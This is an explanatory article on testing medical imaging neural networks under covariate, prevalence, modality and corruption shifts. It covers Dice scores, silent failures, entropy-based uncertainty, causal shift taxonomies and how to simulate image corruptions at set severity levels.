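# Covariate, modality and corruption shifts in testing medical imaging models

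## Why medical imaging models are tested on shifted images

A medical imaging model is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a scan and returns a diagnosis or an outline of an organ or lesion. It learns from scans that experts have labelled. Eventually it receives scans that differ from these, for example because a hospital buys a new scanner, a radiographer changes the settings or a patient moves. Any such difference between the training data and later data is called a distribution shift. Researchers test models on shifted images, which they either collect elsewhere or make by altering ordinary ones, to find out how far accuracy falls and whether the model's uncertainty rises where it is wrong.

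### Scans, voxels and the Dice score

Most of these models are either classifiers or segmentation models. A classifier gives a whole image one label, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a photograph of a mole. A segmentation model labels every pixel as, for example, kidney, tumour or background. In a three-dimensional scan, it labels voxels, which are small boxes of tissue, each with its own brightness value. In *IMPACT-Seg*, Hémon, Boussot and colleagues (2026) trained a network to give each voxel exactly one label, either background or one of 126 anatomical structures.

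Computed tomography (CT) combines X-ray measurements from many angles into a three-dimensional image. It distinguishes tissues by how strongly they weaken the beam, according to IEEE's *X-ray Computed Tomography*. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) detects signals that protons in the body release in response to magnetic fields and radio waves, as NIST's *How Does an MRI Machine Work?* explains. CT and MRI images therefore differ markedly in resolution, contrast and noise. *Foundation Models Meet Medical Image Interpretation* (Jiao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists these differences among the main obstacles to building one model for both.

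The usual mark for a segmentation is the Dice score, the overlap between the region P that the model predicts and the reference region R that an expert has drawn:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap R|}{|P| + |R|}$$

If a radiologist marks 10 voxels as tumour, the model marks 8, and 6 voxels appear in both regions, the Dice score is 2 × 6 / (8 + 10), or about 0.67, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical regions). Counting correct voxels would make the model look better than it is. In a scan of 1,000 voxels, the model has missed 4 tumour voxels and wrongly added 2, so 99.4% of its labels are right, mostly because nearly all the voxels are background. The Dice score leaves out the background voxels on which the model and the radiologist agree.

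The formula needs a reference, which isn't available in everyday use because the model is supposed to save people the work of drawing one. Comparing two predictions with each other is no substitute. Hémon and colleagues do this for pairs of scans of one patient, and they point out that the predictions will agree closely if the model makes the same mistake on both scans.

### Scores at the training hospital and elsewhere

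Developers commonly train a model on most of a collection of labelled scans and test it on the rest. The held-back scans are in-distribution data. They come from the same scanners and the same sort of patients as the training scans, and often the same people drew the outlines. A high score on them is real evidence, but only about similar scans. A network will use any regularity that helps it in training, including accidental ones, such as the typical brightness of an organ on one hospital's machine. Held-back scans from that hospital have the same typical brightness, so the test cannot reveal that the network depends on it.

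A model can lose much of its accuracy on scans from a new hospital. In *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to outline the prostate on MRI scans from a single hospital, where its mean Dice score was 0.93. At five other sites it scored 0.89, 0.86, 0.68, 0.63 and 0.18. Coil type alone doesn't explain the drop, because the best and worst of these five sites both used an endorectal coil (a receiver placed inside the patient), while the training hospital used one on the body's surface. The groups are small, with 12 to 30 scans each, so the exact figures are uncertain, but knowing each site's equipment would not have been enough to predict the ranking.

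The fall in the prostate example is larger than usual. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six diagnostic models with results from both inside and outside the training institution. The median loss was only about 0.03, measured mostly in AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The paper also cites an earlier review of 86 radiology algorithms, 81% of which did worse on outside data, nearly a quarter of them by 0.10 or more. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, models lost 0.12 on average. Because losses vary so widely, the median is a poor guide to how much a model will lose at a particular hospital.

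A model can also fail in only one direction, by missing more disease or by raising more false alarms, and a single summary figure hides this. In the review by Suleman and colleagues, a model that looks for neck fractures on CT still caught about 85% of fractures in an older group of trauma patients, but the share of unbroken necks it correctly cleared dropped from 94% to 70%. (This was the smallest of the six studies, and the reviewers rated its choice of patients as prone to bias.) *NeuroPlast*, a 2026 paper on image classifiers, contains an example of each direction. A chest X-ray model trained on children in Guangzhou caught 99.4% of pneumonias in an outside collection but cleared only 59.4% of the normal images. A skin model trained on images from Vienna recognised only 45.2% of melanomas there, and 18.6% in Barcelona.

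Many developers never test their models on shifted images. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that 18.8% of the studies it covers tested their model on outside data, and none tested it against noise or domain shift (another name for distribution shift).

### Silent failures

Doctors could tolerate some of these errors if the model flagged them. A silent failure is a wrong prediction that goes unflagged because the model's confidence is high. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) describes it as a failure of both the classifier and the confidence score meant to catch the classifier's mistakes.

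In *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022) trained nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network, on 160 chest CT scans of Covid-19 patients from several centres and countries, then ran it on two other public collections. In one outside scan, the network wrongly marked several regions of lung as diseased. Covid lesions often appear as scattered patches, so the false ones looked plausible, and the researchers think even a trained radiologist might not notice them immediately. Such errors misstate how far the infection has spread. Every standard uncertainty score in the comparison failed to flag the scan, and only the researchers' own method, which measures how far the network's internal features lie from those of the training scans, detected the problem.

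They also set an alarm threshold that at least 95% of the training scans stayed under, then counted how many outside scans stayed under it. When they used the network's highest output probability as the confidence score, 84% did. Not all of these were silent failures, because the network segmented some of the outside scans perfectly well. González and colleagues count a scan as a silent failure only if its Dice score is below 0.6 and its uncertainty is low.

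Bungert and colleagues found a plausible reason why a network can be confident about something it gets wrong. They tested a classifier on photographs of skin lesions from a cancer centre whose images they had kept out of training. Some malignant lesions from that centre were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training set, and in those respects they resembled the benign ones. The classifier called them benign with high confidence. Bungert and colleagues compared nine confidence scores on four biomedical tasks, and none reliably prevented such silent failures.

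### Predictive entropy

To flag anything, a model needs a number for its doubt. For each voxel a segmentation network outputs a probability for every possible label, and these add up to 1. Predictive entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. Javanbakhat, Hasan and Lippert (2024), in *Assessing Uncertainty Estimation Methods for 3D Image Segmentation under Distribution Shifts*, use the standard formula

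$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

where p_c is the probability of label c. (For methods that produce several predictions per scan, they average the probabilities first.) Take a voxel with three possible labels and use natural logarithms. If the network is confident and outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), then

$$H = 0.98 \times 0.020 + 2 \times (0.01 \times 4.605) \approx 0.11$$

If it is unsure and outputs (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), then

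$$H = 0.4 \times 0.916 + 2 \times (0.3 \times 1.204) \approx 1.09$$

The maximum entropy for three labels is log 3, about 1.10, so the prediction for the uncertain voxel is very close to a random guess. Computing the entropy for every voxel gives a map of where the model is uncertain in the scan.

Entropy depends only on the predicted probabilities, not on the true labels. Suppose a network misses a tumour completely, assigning a probability of 0.98 to "background" at every voxel. This is a silent failure, because the Dice score for the tumour is 0 but the uncertainty map shows low uncertainty everywhere.

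### Limited knowledge and ambiguous images

A network's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. *ValUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the part that comes from ambiguity in the image, such as when one object hides another. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and suitable extra training images can reduce it.

Images of lung nodules can be ambiguous even to radiologists. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) uses a public set of chest CT images, each annotated by four radiologists. They disagree more about whether a nodule is present than about where its edge runs, and for some images three of the four outlines are empty. No amount of training data would let a model determine which radiologist is right. By contrast, a scan from an unfamiliar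 machine may be perfectly clear to a radiologist but differ from the images the model was trained on.

The usual way to separate the two parts needs several predictions for the same image, for example from several networks trained separately. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of the individual entropies stands for the ambiguity of the image, and whatever is left over stands for the model's limited knowledge:

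$$\underbrace{H(\text{average prediction})}_{\text{total}} - \underbrace{\text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})}_{\text{ambiguous image}} = \underbrace{\text{disagreement}}_{\text{limited knowledge}}$$

The uncertain voxel's prediction of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) could be the average of ten networks' outputs. If every network outputs (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), their average entropy is 1.09, the same as the total entropy of the averaged prediction. The difference between total and average entropy measures disagreement among the networks, and here it is zero. If instead four networks give kidney a probability of 1, three do the same for tumour and three for background, the averaged prediction and the total entropy are unchanged. But each network's own entropy is now zero, so all of the uncertainty is disagreement. With a single network, the difference is always zero because there are no other outputs to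 average.

In theory, a shifted image should raise the disagreement between predictions and leave the other part of the uncertainty unchanged. Kahl and colleagues could separate the two parts on artificial scans of spheres and cubes, but not reliably on real images. Christensen and colleagues tested 19 combinations of methods on three medical datasets. The measure that theory recommends for a task was usually the better one, but the two parts were still not fully separated. One cause is that separately trained networks can make nearly the same prediction, which leaves almost no disagreement to measure. Blur makes an image unfamiliar, but it also destroys detail, which makes the image more ambiguous for anyone. Higher entropy on blurred scans therefore does not prove that the model is responding to the unfamiliarity.

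### Accuracy and uncertainty under shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, argued that uncertainty is most worth testing under shift. Developers can adjust a model's probabilities after training to match its accuracy on held-out data. This works well as long as the data stay the same, but it can fail after even a mild change. Ovadia and colleagues expected accuracy to drop as the shift grew, and hoped that entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, would rise. A test under shift should therefore report both the loss of accuracy and the change in uncertainty, because neither can be worked out from the other.

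If neither accuracy nor uncertainty changes, the shift was harmless. If accuracy falls and uncertainty rises on the cases the model gets wrong, the model is less useful, but a person can step in. If accuracy falls and uncertainty doesn't change, the model fails silently. Javanbakhat and colleagues saw this on blurred MRI scans of the hippocampus, a small structure in the brain. The Dice score fell for all four methods they compared, but entropy was high for only two. The researchers described the other two, a single network and a group of separately trained networks, as "confidently wrong" because their entropy stayed low.

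Uncertainty estimates often remain partly useful on shifted images. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), mild noise and blur cut the Dice score from 0.764 to 0.517, and stronger noise and blur, combined with a fourfold loss of resolution, cut it to 0.186. A second score measures how well uncertainty separates wrong pixels from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It fell from 0.765 to 0.648 under the mild shift but was 0.655 under the strong one, so it did not decline further as the segmentation got much worse. Uncertainty was still better than chance at identifying wrong pixels, but too weak to rely on for single pixels.

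Uncertainty can also rise when nothing is wrong, and a model that was unsure about everything would never fail silently but would be useless. A check described in *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) would flag about 35 of every 100 scans, of which roughly 15 would be real failures and 20 false alarms. Whether that saves time depends on how long a clinician needs to check and correct a flagged outline compared with drawing one from scratch.

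Javanbakhat and colleagues sort their tests into three kinds of shift. A covariate shift changes the distribution of input images but not the correct label for any given image, and their examples are blurred and rotated scans of the hippocampus. A modality shift moves the model to a different imaging technique, as when a network trained on abdominal CT has to segment MRI. A corruption shift degrades the images with artefacts such as noise, blur or missing regions, so blur can count as either a covariate or a corruption shift. To test corruption, they blanked out rectangles at random places in kidney scans.

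## Deciding which kind of shift a test represents

The three labels that Javanbakhat and colleagues use overlap. Their covariate and corruption tests have the same purpose, to try a model on its usual task with data from other sources or conditions. The two tests differ only in the operation, and even that distinction is weak, because a caption in their appendix describes the blurred and rotated scans from the covariate tests as "corrupted". Modality shift is distinct because it is the only one of their tests that uses naturally different images.

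Calling a shift a "covariate shift" implies that the correct answer for any given image stays the same. If the answer changes, the test penalises a model for errors that nobody could have avoided.

### The formal definition of covariate shift

Let X be the image and Y the correct label, such as a diagnosis or an outline. P(X) describes how often each kind of image turns up, and P(Y|X) how likely each label is for a given image. Under covariate shift, the first changes and the second does not:

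$$P_{\text{train}}(X) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(Y|X) = P_{\text{test}}(Y|X)$$

Suppose a skin clinic photographs 1,000 moles, of which 320 are irregular and 680 are round. Half of the irregular moles (160) and 40 of the round ones are malignant. A model trained on these photographs learns to give an irregular mole a 50% chance of being malignant. Another clinic sees only 100 irregular moles in every 1,000, but the risk of malignancy for each shape is the same. This is covariate shift, because only the mix of images has changed, so the model's 50% estimate is still right.

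Now suppose the model is used in a clinic where cancer is rarer, with 50 malignant moles in 1,000 instead of 200. Malignant and benign moles look the same as before, so 80% of the malignant ones and 20% of the benign ones are irregular. That makes 40 malignant and 190 benign irregular moles, so the true chance that an irregular mole is malignant is 40/230, or about 17%, but the model still outputs 50%. This is called prevalence shift. P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed, so P(Y|X) changes too.

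A model can fail under covariate shift even though P(Y|X) stays the same, because a trained network only approximates P(Y|X) and does so best for the images it saw most often. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, explain that learning from limited data favours simple functions that work well on common training images and may work badly on others. A standard remedy is to weight each training image by p_test(x)/p_train(x), so that images typical of the new setting count for more. This helps only if the training set contains such images, so it cannot correct for blur if every training scan is sharp.

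### One change, several names

Ovadia and colleagues call any altered image a case of covariate shift if its true label is still one of the classes the model knows, so their noisy and blurred photographs qualify. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, assembled 15 "corruptions" of handwritten digits, including rotation, noise and artificial fog. A rotated image is therefore a covariate shift for Javanbakhat and colleagues and a corruption for Mu and Gilmer. One test can be both, because "corruption" refers to the alteration of the image and "covariate shift" to the resulting change in the probabilities.

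Papers classify a change of scanner in several ways. Dombrowski and colleagues treat acquisition shift as a type of covariate shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) lists scanner differences under both covariate shift and conditional shift, where P(X|Y) changes. Both classifications can be correct, since a new scanner alters how images look in general and how diseased images look in particular.

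It is harder to tell whether P(Y|X) stays the same on a new machine. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) from vital signs and fails at a second hospital, where the inputs have a different distribution. Investigators assume covariate shift and reweight the data, with little effect. The model actually fails because the two hospitals' monitors give different readings for the same patient, so a given reading no longer indicates the same risk. The right fix is to calibrate the monitors. The same can happen with scans if a brightness that indicated one tissue on the old machine indicates another on the new one.

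### Five shifts sorted by cause

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, address this ambiguity by adding a third variable, Z, for the patient's real anatomy, which the image records imperfectly. To decide whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image, they imagine editing the image before anyone labelled it. If the edit could have changed the label, the image causes the label. An edit could change an outline drawn by a radiologist but not a biopsy result, because the laboratory examines tissue rather than the image. Two sets of labels for the same skin photographs can therefore have opposite causal directions if doctors assigned one set by eye and a laboratory supplied the other.

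The joint probability of anatomy, image and label then splits into three factors, depending on the direction:

$$\text{image causes label:}\quad P(Z)\,P(X|Z)\,P(Y|X)$$

$$\text{label causes image:}\quad P(Y)\,P(Z|Y)\,P(X|Z)$$

Each of their five shifts is a change in one factor.

| Shift | What changes | Causal direction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | P(Z) | image causes label | older patients |
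| Annotation | P(Y\|X) | image causes label | trainees draw the outlines instead of senior radiologists |
| Prevalence | P(Y) | label causes image | a rarer disease |
| Manifestation | P(Z\|Y) | label causes image | the same disease alters the anatomy differently |
| Acquisition | P(X\|Z) | either | another scanner, resolution, protocol or modality |

The kind of shift matters because the remedies differ. Under population shift, a predictor that is correct for one population is correct for the other, provided the training data covered the range of anatomy it meets. Engineers can correct prevalence shift if they know the new disease rate, for instance from an epidemiological study. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution for annotation shift other than relabelling some of the data, and none for manifestation shift without strong assumptions about how the disease's appearance has changed.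 For acquisition shift, engineers commonly resample scans to one resolution and standardise their brightness, and some translate one modality into another.

Castro and colleagues roughly equate "covariate shift" with population shift, while Dombrowski and colleagues use the term more broadly. In Castro and colleagues' scheme, the blurred scans, rotated scans, blanked-out scans and MRI from the 2024 comparison all belong in the acquisition row, because each is intended to change how the image records the anatomy. These tests therefore don't measure how a model handles a change in patients, disease or labelling.

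Bungert and colleagues use two of these five categories, acquisition and manifestation, and add corruption, which covers computer-made changes such as noise and altered brightness. They tested acquisition shift by leaving the images from one clinic or collection out of training, and manifestation shift by leaving out certain forms of a disease, such as lung nodules with spiky edges. Unlike the scheme of Javanbakhat and colleagues, theirs has no modality shift but includes a change in the disease itself. Corruption and acquisition shift both alter P(X|Z), but differ in whether a computer or a hospital made the change.

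These labels describe how the researchers built each test, but a test can also include other kinds of shift. Bungert and colleagues kept the cancer centre's skin images out of training, and these counted as an acquisition shift. However, some malignant lesions in those images looked like the benign ones in the training set, which has at least as much to do with the patients and their disease as with the camera. Brightening a photograph, one of the artificial changes, also interfered with the evidence for the diagnosis, because it made the skin look smoother and a malignant lesion look benign.

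### Sorting four tests

Castro and colleagues recommend collecting everything known about how the images and labels came about, settling the causal direction and then looking for each kind of mismatch. Mu and Gilmer add a condition for altered images, which is that a person must still see the same label. Combining the two gives four questions to ask of any test:

1. Did someone produce the label by looking at the image, or does it come from elsewhere, such as a biopsy?
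2. What did the shift change: the patients, the disease rate, the disease's appearance, the imaging or the labelling?
3. Could an expert who saw only the shifted image still give the reference label?
4. Did anything else change at the same time?

If the answer to the third question is no, "covariate shift" is the wrong name.

Rotating a brain scan by 30 degrees moves the anatomy within the picture but doesn't change it, so in Castro and colleagues' terms this is an acquisition shift. If the label is an outline that an expert drew on the scan, the tester has to rotate the outline too. An expert could still draw the same shape in the new position, so the test is a clean covariate shift. With other images, rotation can change the correct label, as when a handwritten 6 is turned upside down and becomes a 9. Mu and Gilmer therefore chose corruption strengths at which people could still read the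 digits, and inspected the results by eye.

A test on a new scanner is a pure acquisition shift if the same patients go through both machines and the same expert outlines both sets of scans. It is also a covariate shift, as long as the expert reads both kinds of image in the same way. Usually, though, a new scanner comes with a new hospital and different patients. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) uses one public collection of chest X-rays for training and another for testing, and lists the change as a combined scanner, prevalence and population shift. Castro and colleagues give the example of a brain tumour model that moves from a research centre with a powerful scanner and mostly older patients to ordinary clinics with weaker scanners. If its accuracy falls, the cause may be the scanner, the patients' ages, or both.

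When a model trained on CT receives MRI, the imaging changes, so Castro and colleagues would call this an acquisition shift too. A radiologist can outline the liver on either kind of scan, so in that sense the correct label stays the same and the definition of covariate shift is met. But meeting the definition means little here, because the training set contains nothing that looks like MRI and the model has had no chance to learn P(Y|X) for such images. It is useful to name modality shift separately to warn readers of this.

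A test on a new modality can also change the patients, the organ or the scanning protocol. The abdominal collection that Javanbakhat and colleagues used has 500 CT scans and 100 MRI scans from 600 people, so the MRI scans show different patients. In a more extreme case, *MID* (2026) introduces a measure of how far one set of images and outlines lies from another. The distance from abdominal CT to MRI scans of the prostate and of the heart was about 85 times the baseline level. But the organ and the scanning protocol had changed along with the modality, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the distance is due to MRI.

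The hardest case to classify is a kidney scan in which a tester has set a rectangular block to zero. If the block is well away from the kidneys, an expert would draw the same outlines as before. If it hides part of a kidney's edge, the expert could probably infer the missing part from the rest. But if it completely covers a small tumour, the reference segmentation still labels those voxels as tumour, although the tumour is no longer visible in the image. Blank patches were not a sign of tumour in the training scans, but some now have that label, so P(Y|X) has changed and the covariate shift assumption fails.

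Such a test set can therefore contain scans for which the assumption holds and scans for which it doesn't. No model can find a tumour that isn't in the image, so part of the fall in the Dice score comes from missing information, not a weakness of the model. High uncertainty is the right response inside the block. A tester can distinguish the two causes by recording where each block falls and scoring the hidden voxels separately. One of the digit corruptions, a spatter of blotches, also hides parts of the image, but the blotches are small and people can still recognise the digit.

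### Shifts that the three categories leave out

Blurring, rotating, blanking out and changing the modality all alter the image, so none of them tests what happens when the disease becomes rarer. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which concerns early esophageal cancer, describes prevalence shift as clinically important and says common development methods handle it poorly. A change in prevalence affects the model's probabilities, the right threshold for raising an alarm and the measurement of its performance. The skin model above, which outputs 50% where the true figure is 17%, would send many people for needless biopsies even if every photograph were perfect.

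Labels can also change their meaning. Dombrowski and colleagues give the example of hazy patches on a chest X-ray, which a doctor might have labelled as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as Covid-19 pneumonia afterwards. Butler and colleagues call such changes definition-level shifts. One of their examples is sepsis. Its criteria were revised from signs of inflammation to signs of failing organs, which changed who counted as having it. Testers cannot simulate this kind of shift by altering images, because the correct answer changes while the images stay the same.

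The categories of covariate, modality and corruption shift also leave out classes that first appear at test time. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) calls this semantic shift and keeps it separate from covariate shift. A classifier trained only on "benign mole" and "melanoma" has no correct output for a different skin disease, so the tester cannot measure accuracy on that image and can only check whether the model is uncertain.

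Several of these changes tend to occur together. Butler and colleagues write that such joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare. A test that isolates one change is easier to interpret than a test at a new hospital, but it is less like the conditions in which the model will be used.

### Telling prevalence shift from covariate shift automatically

Someone who alters images knows what has changed. A hospital whose incoming scans start to look different does not, and a wrong guess can do harm. Adjusting a model's outputs for a new disease rate helps under prevalence shift, but it can badly damage calibration if the real cause is a new scanner. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, developed a procedure that tells the two apart without labels for the new images. It needs a reference set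 of images typical of those on which the model was validated, and it works as follows:

1. Compare the classifier's output probabilities on the new images with those on the reference set. Separately, compare the images' features, which are lists of numbers that a second network, trained without labels, extracts from each image. Statistical tests decide whether either difference is larger than chance would produce.
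2. If there is a difference, estimate the new disease rate from the classifier's outputs, and resample the reference set so that it has the same rate.
3. Compare the features again. If the difference has gone, the cause is prevalence shift alone. If it remains, covariate shift is present.
4. In the second case, compare the outputs again as well. If they differed before the resampling and no longer do, both shifts are present. Otherwise there is only covariate shift.

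The procedure needs to compare both outputs and features because each comparison misses shifts that the other detects. Outputs follow the disease rate closely but barely respond to changes unrelated to the disease. On chest X-rays, comparing outputs detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women. On mammograms, with 250 examinations, it detected 25% of scanner changes, while comparing features from any trained network detected at least 80%. Comparing features worked less well for prevalence, detecting fewer than half of those shifts even with 1,000 images.

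Roschewitz and colleagues tested the full procedure on public chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They created shifts by drawing samples with, for example, more images from one scanner, and repeated each test 200 times. With 500 images, the procedure correctly identified prevalence shift 85% of the time on average, and acquisition shift 89% of the time (for mammograms they used 250 examinations of four images each). With 1,000 images, the figure for prevalence shift rose to 95%. Mixed shifts were harder to identify. With 1,000 images, the procedure identified them correctly 85% of the time on average, but only 75% of the time for one chest X-ray collection.

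These are good results for a method that uses no labels, but it cannot separate population shift from acquisition shift and reports both as "covariate shift". It was tested only on classification tasks, and none involved artificial blur or noise. A reviewer objected that changed outputs might only mean that the classifier works badly on the new images. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that this is why they look at features as well as outputs. That answers only part of the objection, because the estimate of the disease rate in step 2 still comes from the classifier. This estimate assumes that diseased and healthy images look as they did before, which may not be true with a new scanner.

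The 2024 version of the paper also shows how easy it is to confuse the definitions. It states that P(Y|X) stays fixed under prevalence shift, which the mole example contradicts. In their 2025 reply to reviewers, the researchers explained that they had meant P(X|Y). Anyone who has reference labels can check for prevalence shift without the procedure, by comparing how common the disease is in each set.

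### The case for simple labels

Castro and colleagues' scheme is more precise, but it requires facts about patients, scanners and labelling that a public dataset may not include. They acknowledge that the causal direction can be hard to establish without these facts. For instance, a label taken from a radiology report may reflect blood tests as well as the image. Butler and colleagues also favour causal diagrams, but note that diagrams of real systems are often wrong or incomplete.

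The simple labels avoid the problem because they name tests that a laboratory can build. Anyone with a labelled test set can blur, rotate or blank out its scans without changing the patients or the disease rate, so any fall in accuracy is due to the alteration. A modality test needs a second labelled collection and gives less control, but other researchers can still tell from its name what they need to repeat it. *MID* also names its tests after a change of modality, a change of anatomy and imaging artefacts.

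The term "covariate shift" is too broad to describe a test on its own. Javanbakhat and colleagues write that they added Gaussian noise (random changes to each voxel) in their hippocampus test, but their figures and results refer to Gaussian blur, which smooths the image. Both would count as covariate shift, so the term doesn't show which one they used. A usable description includes the operation and its strength, any other differences between the two sets of images, and whether an expert could still determine the reference label from the shifted scan.

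## Altering test images to simulate covariate and corruption shifts

A tester with labelled scans but no second hospital can make shifted images on a computer. The usual order of work is:

1. Choose changes that the imaging technique can really produce.
2. Set severity levels for each change, usually three or five, and look at the results.
3. Apply the changes to the test set only.
4. Keep the reference labels if the anatomy stays in place, and transform them along with the image if it moves.
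5. Fix the random seeds, so that every method in the comparison receives the same altered images.
6. Run the trained model on each altered set and on the original one.

These steps are all easy to program, but most can go wrong without an error message and still produce a believable score.

### Six operations and the faults they imitate

In these formulas, x(v) is the brightness of the original image at voxel v, and x′(v) is its brightness after the change.

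| Operation | Formula | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | $x'(v) = x(v) + \varepsilon,\ \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2)$ | electronic noise in the detector |
| Gaussian blur | $x'(v) = \sum_u w_u\, x(v+u),\ w_u \propto e^{-\lVert u\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}$ | poor focus in a camera or microscope, and roughly, low resolution in a scanner |
| Rotation by θ | $x'(v) = x(R_\theta^{-1} v)$ | a patient lying at a different angle |
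| MRI bias field | $x'(v) = b(v)\,x(v)$, with b varying smoothly | an uneven radio-frequency field |
| Gamma change | $x'(v) = x(v)^\gamma$, with x scaled from 0 to 1 | different contrast settings or image processing, but no single fault |
| Zero-filled block | $x'(v) = 0$ inside the block | no fault closely |

Noise in MRI needs a different formula. The scanner measures two signals, each with its own Gaussian noise, and combines them into one brightness that cannot be negative:

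$$x' = \sqrt{(x + \varepsilon_1)^2 + \varepsilon_2^2}$$

Rician noise looks much like ordinary additive noise in bright tissue, but it also raises the black background above zero. *ROOD-MRI* (Boone, Biparva and colleagues, 2022) includes it as one of 11 changes to brain scans.

The bias field makes the same tissue look brighter in one part of a scan than in another. It comes mostly from unevenness in the radio-frequency field that excites the protons, according to *Segmenting Medical MRI via Recurrent Decoding Cell* (2019). Software usually simulates it with a smooth polynomial.

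Zero-filled blocks are the least realistic of the six. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, present them as susceptibility artefacts, the signal loss near metal implants. But metal also distorts how the nearby anatomy appears, and the signal loss surrounds the implant, whereas their blocks are placed at random. The blocks are better understood as a test of missing information. Their brightness also depends on the intensity scale. Zero is black in a raw MRI scan, but on the standard CT scale it is the value of water, which is close to soft tissue, and in a scan standardised to a mean of zero it is average brightness.

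The right changes to a test image depend on the imaging technique. *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) lists corruptions for each kind of image. Ultrasound images get speckle, a grainy pattern caused by scattered sound waves. Images of microscope slides get stain deposits and air bubbles, and close-up photographs of moles get black corners and stray characters from the camera's display.

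### Severity levels

A severity level is only a label for a setting. *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification* (Hasan, Martuza and Alghamdi, 2026) uses noise with σ = 0.05s on blood-smear photographs, where s is the level (1, 2 or 3) and brightness runs from 0 to 1. Suppose we apply this rule to a scan in which normal tissue has a brightness of 0.50 and a lesion has a brightness of 0.60. The computer draws a random number of +0.8 for one normal voxel and −0.6 for one lesion voxel, then multiplies both by σ.

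| Level | σ | Normal voxel | Lesion voxel | Chance that a random normal voxel outshines a random lesion voxel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 32% |

From level 2 onwards, these two voxels are in the wrong order. But averaged over 100 voxels, the noise at level 3 has a standard deviation of only 0.015, far less than the gap of 0.10, so anyone who looks at the whole region can still find the lesion. A network that relies on small neighbourhoods may not.

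This may explain a result from Boone and colleagues. When they raised the noise from 0.16 to 0.32 of the image's standard deviation, their network's mean Dice score fell by at least half on all three tasks. A trained reader could still outline the lesions at 0.80, the highest level. The researchers also show a T-shaped brain structure that is obvious in the clean scan but indistinguishable in the noisy one through a window of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels, the size of the network's filters. A second network, whose first layers compare distant parts of the scan, was more robust to noise.

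Ideally, the levels of alteration would cover the range found in hospital scans. Boone and colleagues found few measurements of that range, so they chose their levels by eye, based on experience with scans from many sites. They warn that other tasks may need different levels. Covering the range would also not establish whether a given level predicts a model's score at a real hospital.

The same severity level can therefore mean very different amounts of corruption. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of white blood cells, Kujur (2026) adds noise with a standard deviation of 4s at level s, on a scale from 0 to 255. His level 5 is 20/255, or about 0.08, which lies between levels 1 and 2 in the other blood-smear study. For brain MRI, *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) uses noise of at most 0.20 standard deviations, a quarter of the highest level in Boone and colleagues' benchmark.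 A claim that a model "withstands severe noise" is hard to interpret unless the noise setting is reported.

Levels can also be too high. *Hetero-modal learning and corruption-resistant hetero-modal inference for joint segmentation* (2026) describes changes strong enough to make a scan almost or completely unusable, including noise with a standard deviation of 3 and contrast cut to between 0 and 10% of normal. These settings suit the paper's purpose of training a network to ignore one ruined scan when it has others of the same patient. In a test with a single scan, they would leave nothing to segment, and the test could only sensibly check whether the model's uncertainty rises. Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal's zero patches come close to this at the top setting, where 14 patches, each 30 pixels wide, could hide up to 77% of a slice of 128 × 128 pixels if none overlapped.

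### Where the change belongs in the preprocessing

Many pipelines standardise each scan by subtracting its mean brightness μ and dividing by its standard deviation, sd. Suppose a tester first multiplies the contrast by a positive number a and adds c to the brightness. The new mean is aμ + c and the new standard deviation is a·sd, so standardising gives

$$\frac{(ax + c) - (a\mu + c)}{a \cdot \text{sd}} = \frac{x - \mu}{\text{sd}}$$

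If standardisation undoes a change to the image, the network receives the same numbers as before, so its accuracy and uncertainty cannot change and it appears perfectly robust. Standardisation does not undo noise, blur or gamma changes, or restore detail lost when the software cut off brightness values at the top of the scale. The simplest check is to compare the numbers that reach the network with and without the change.

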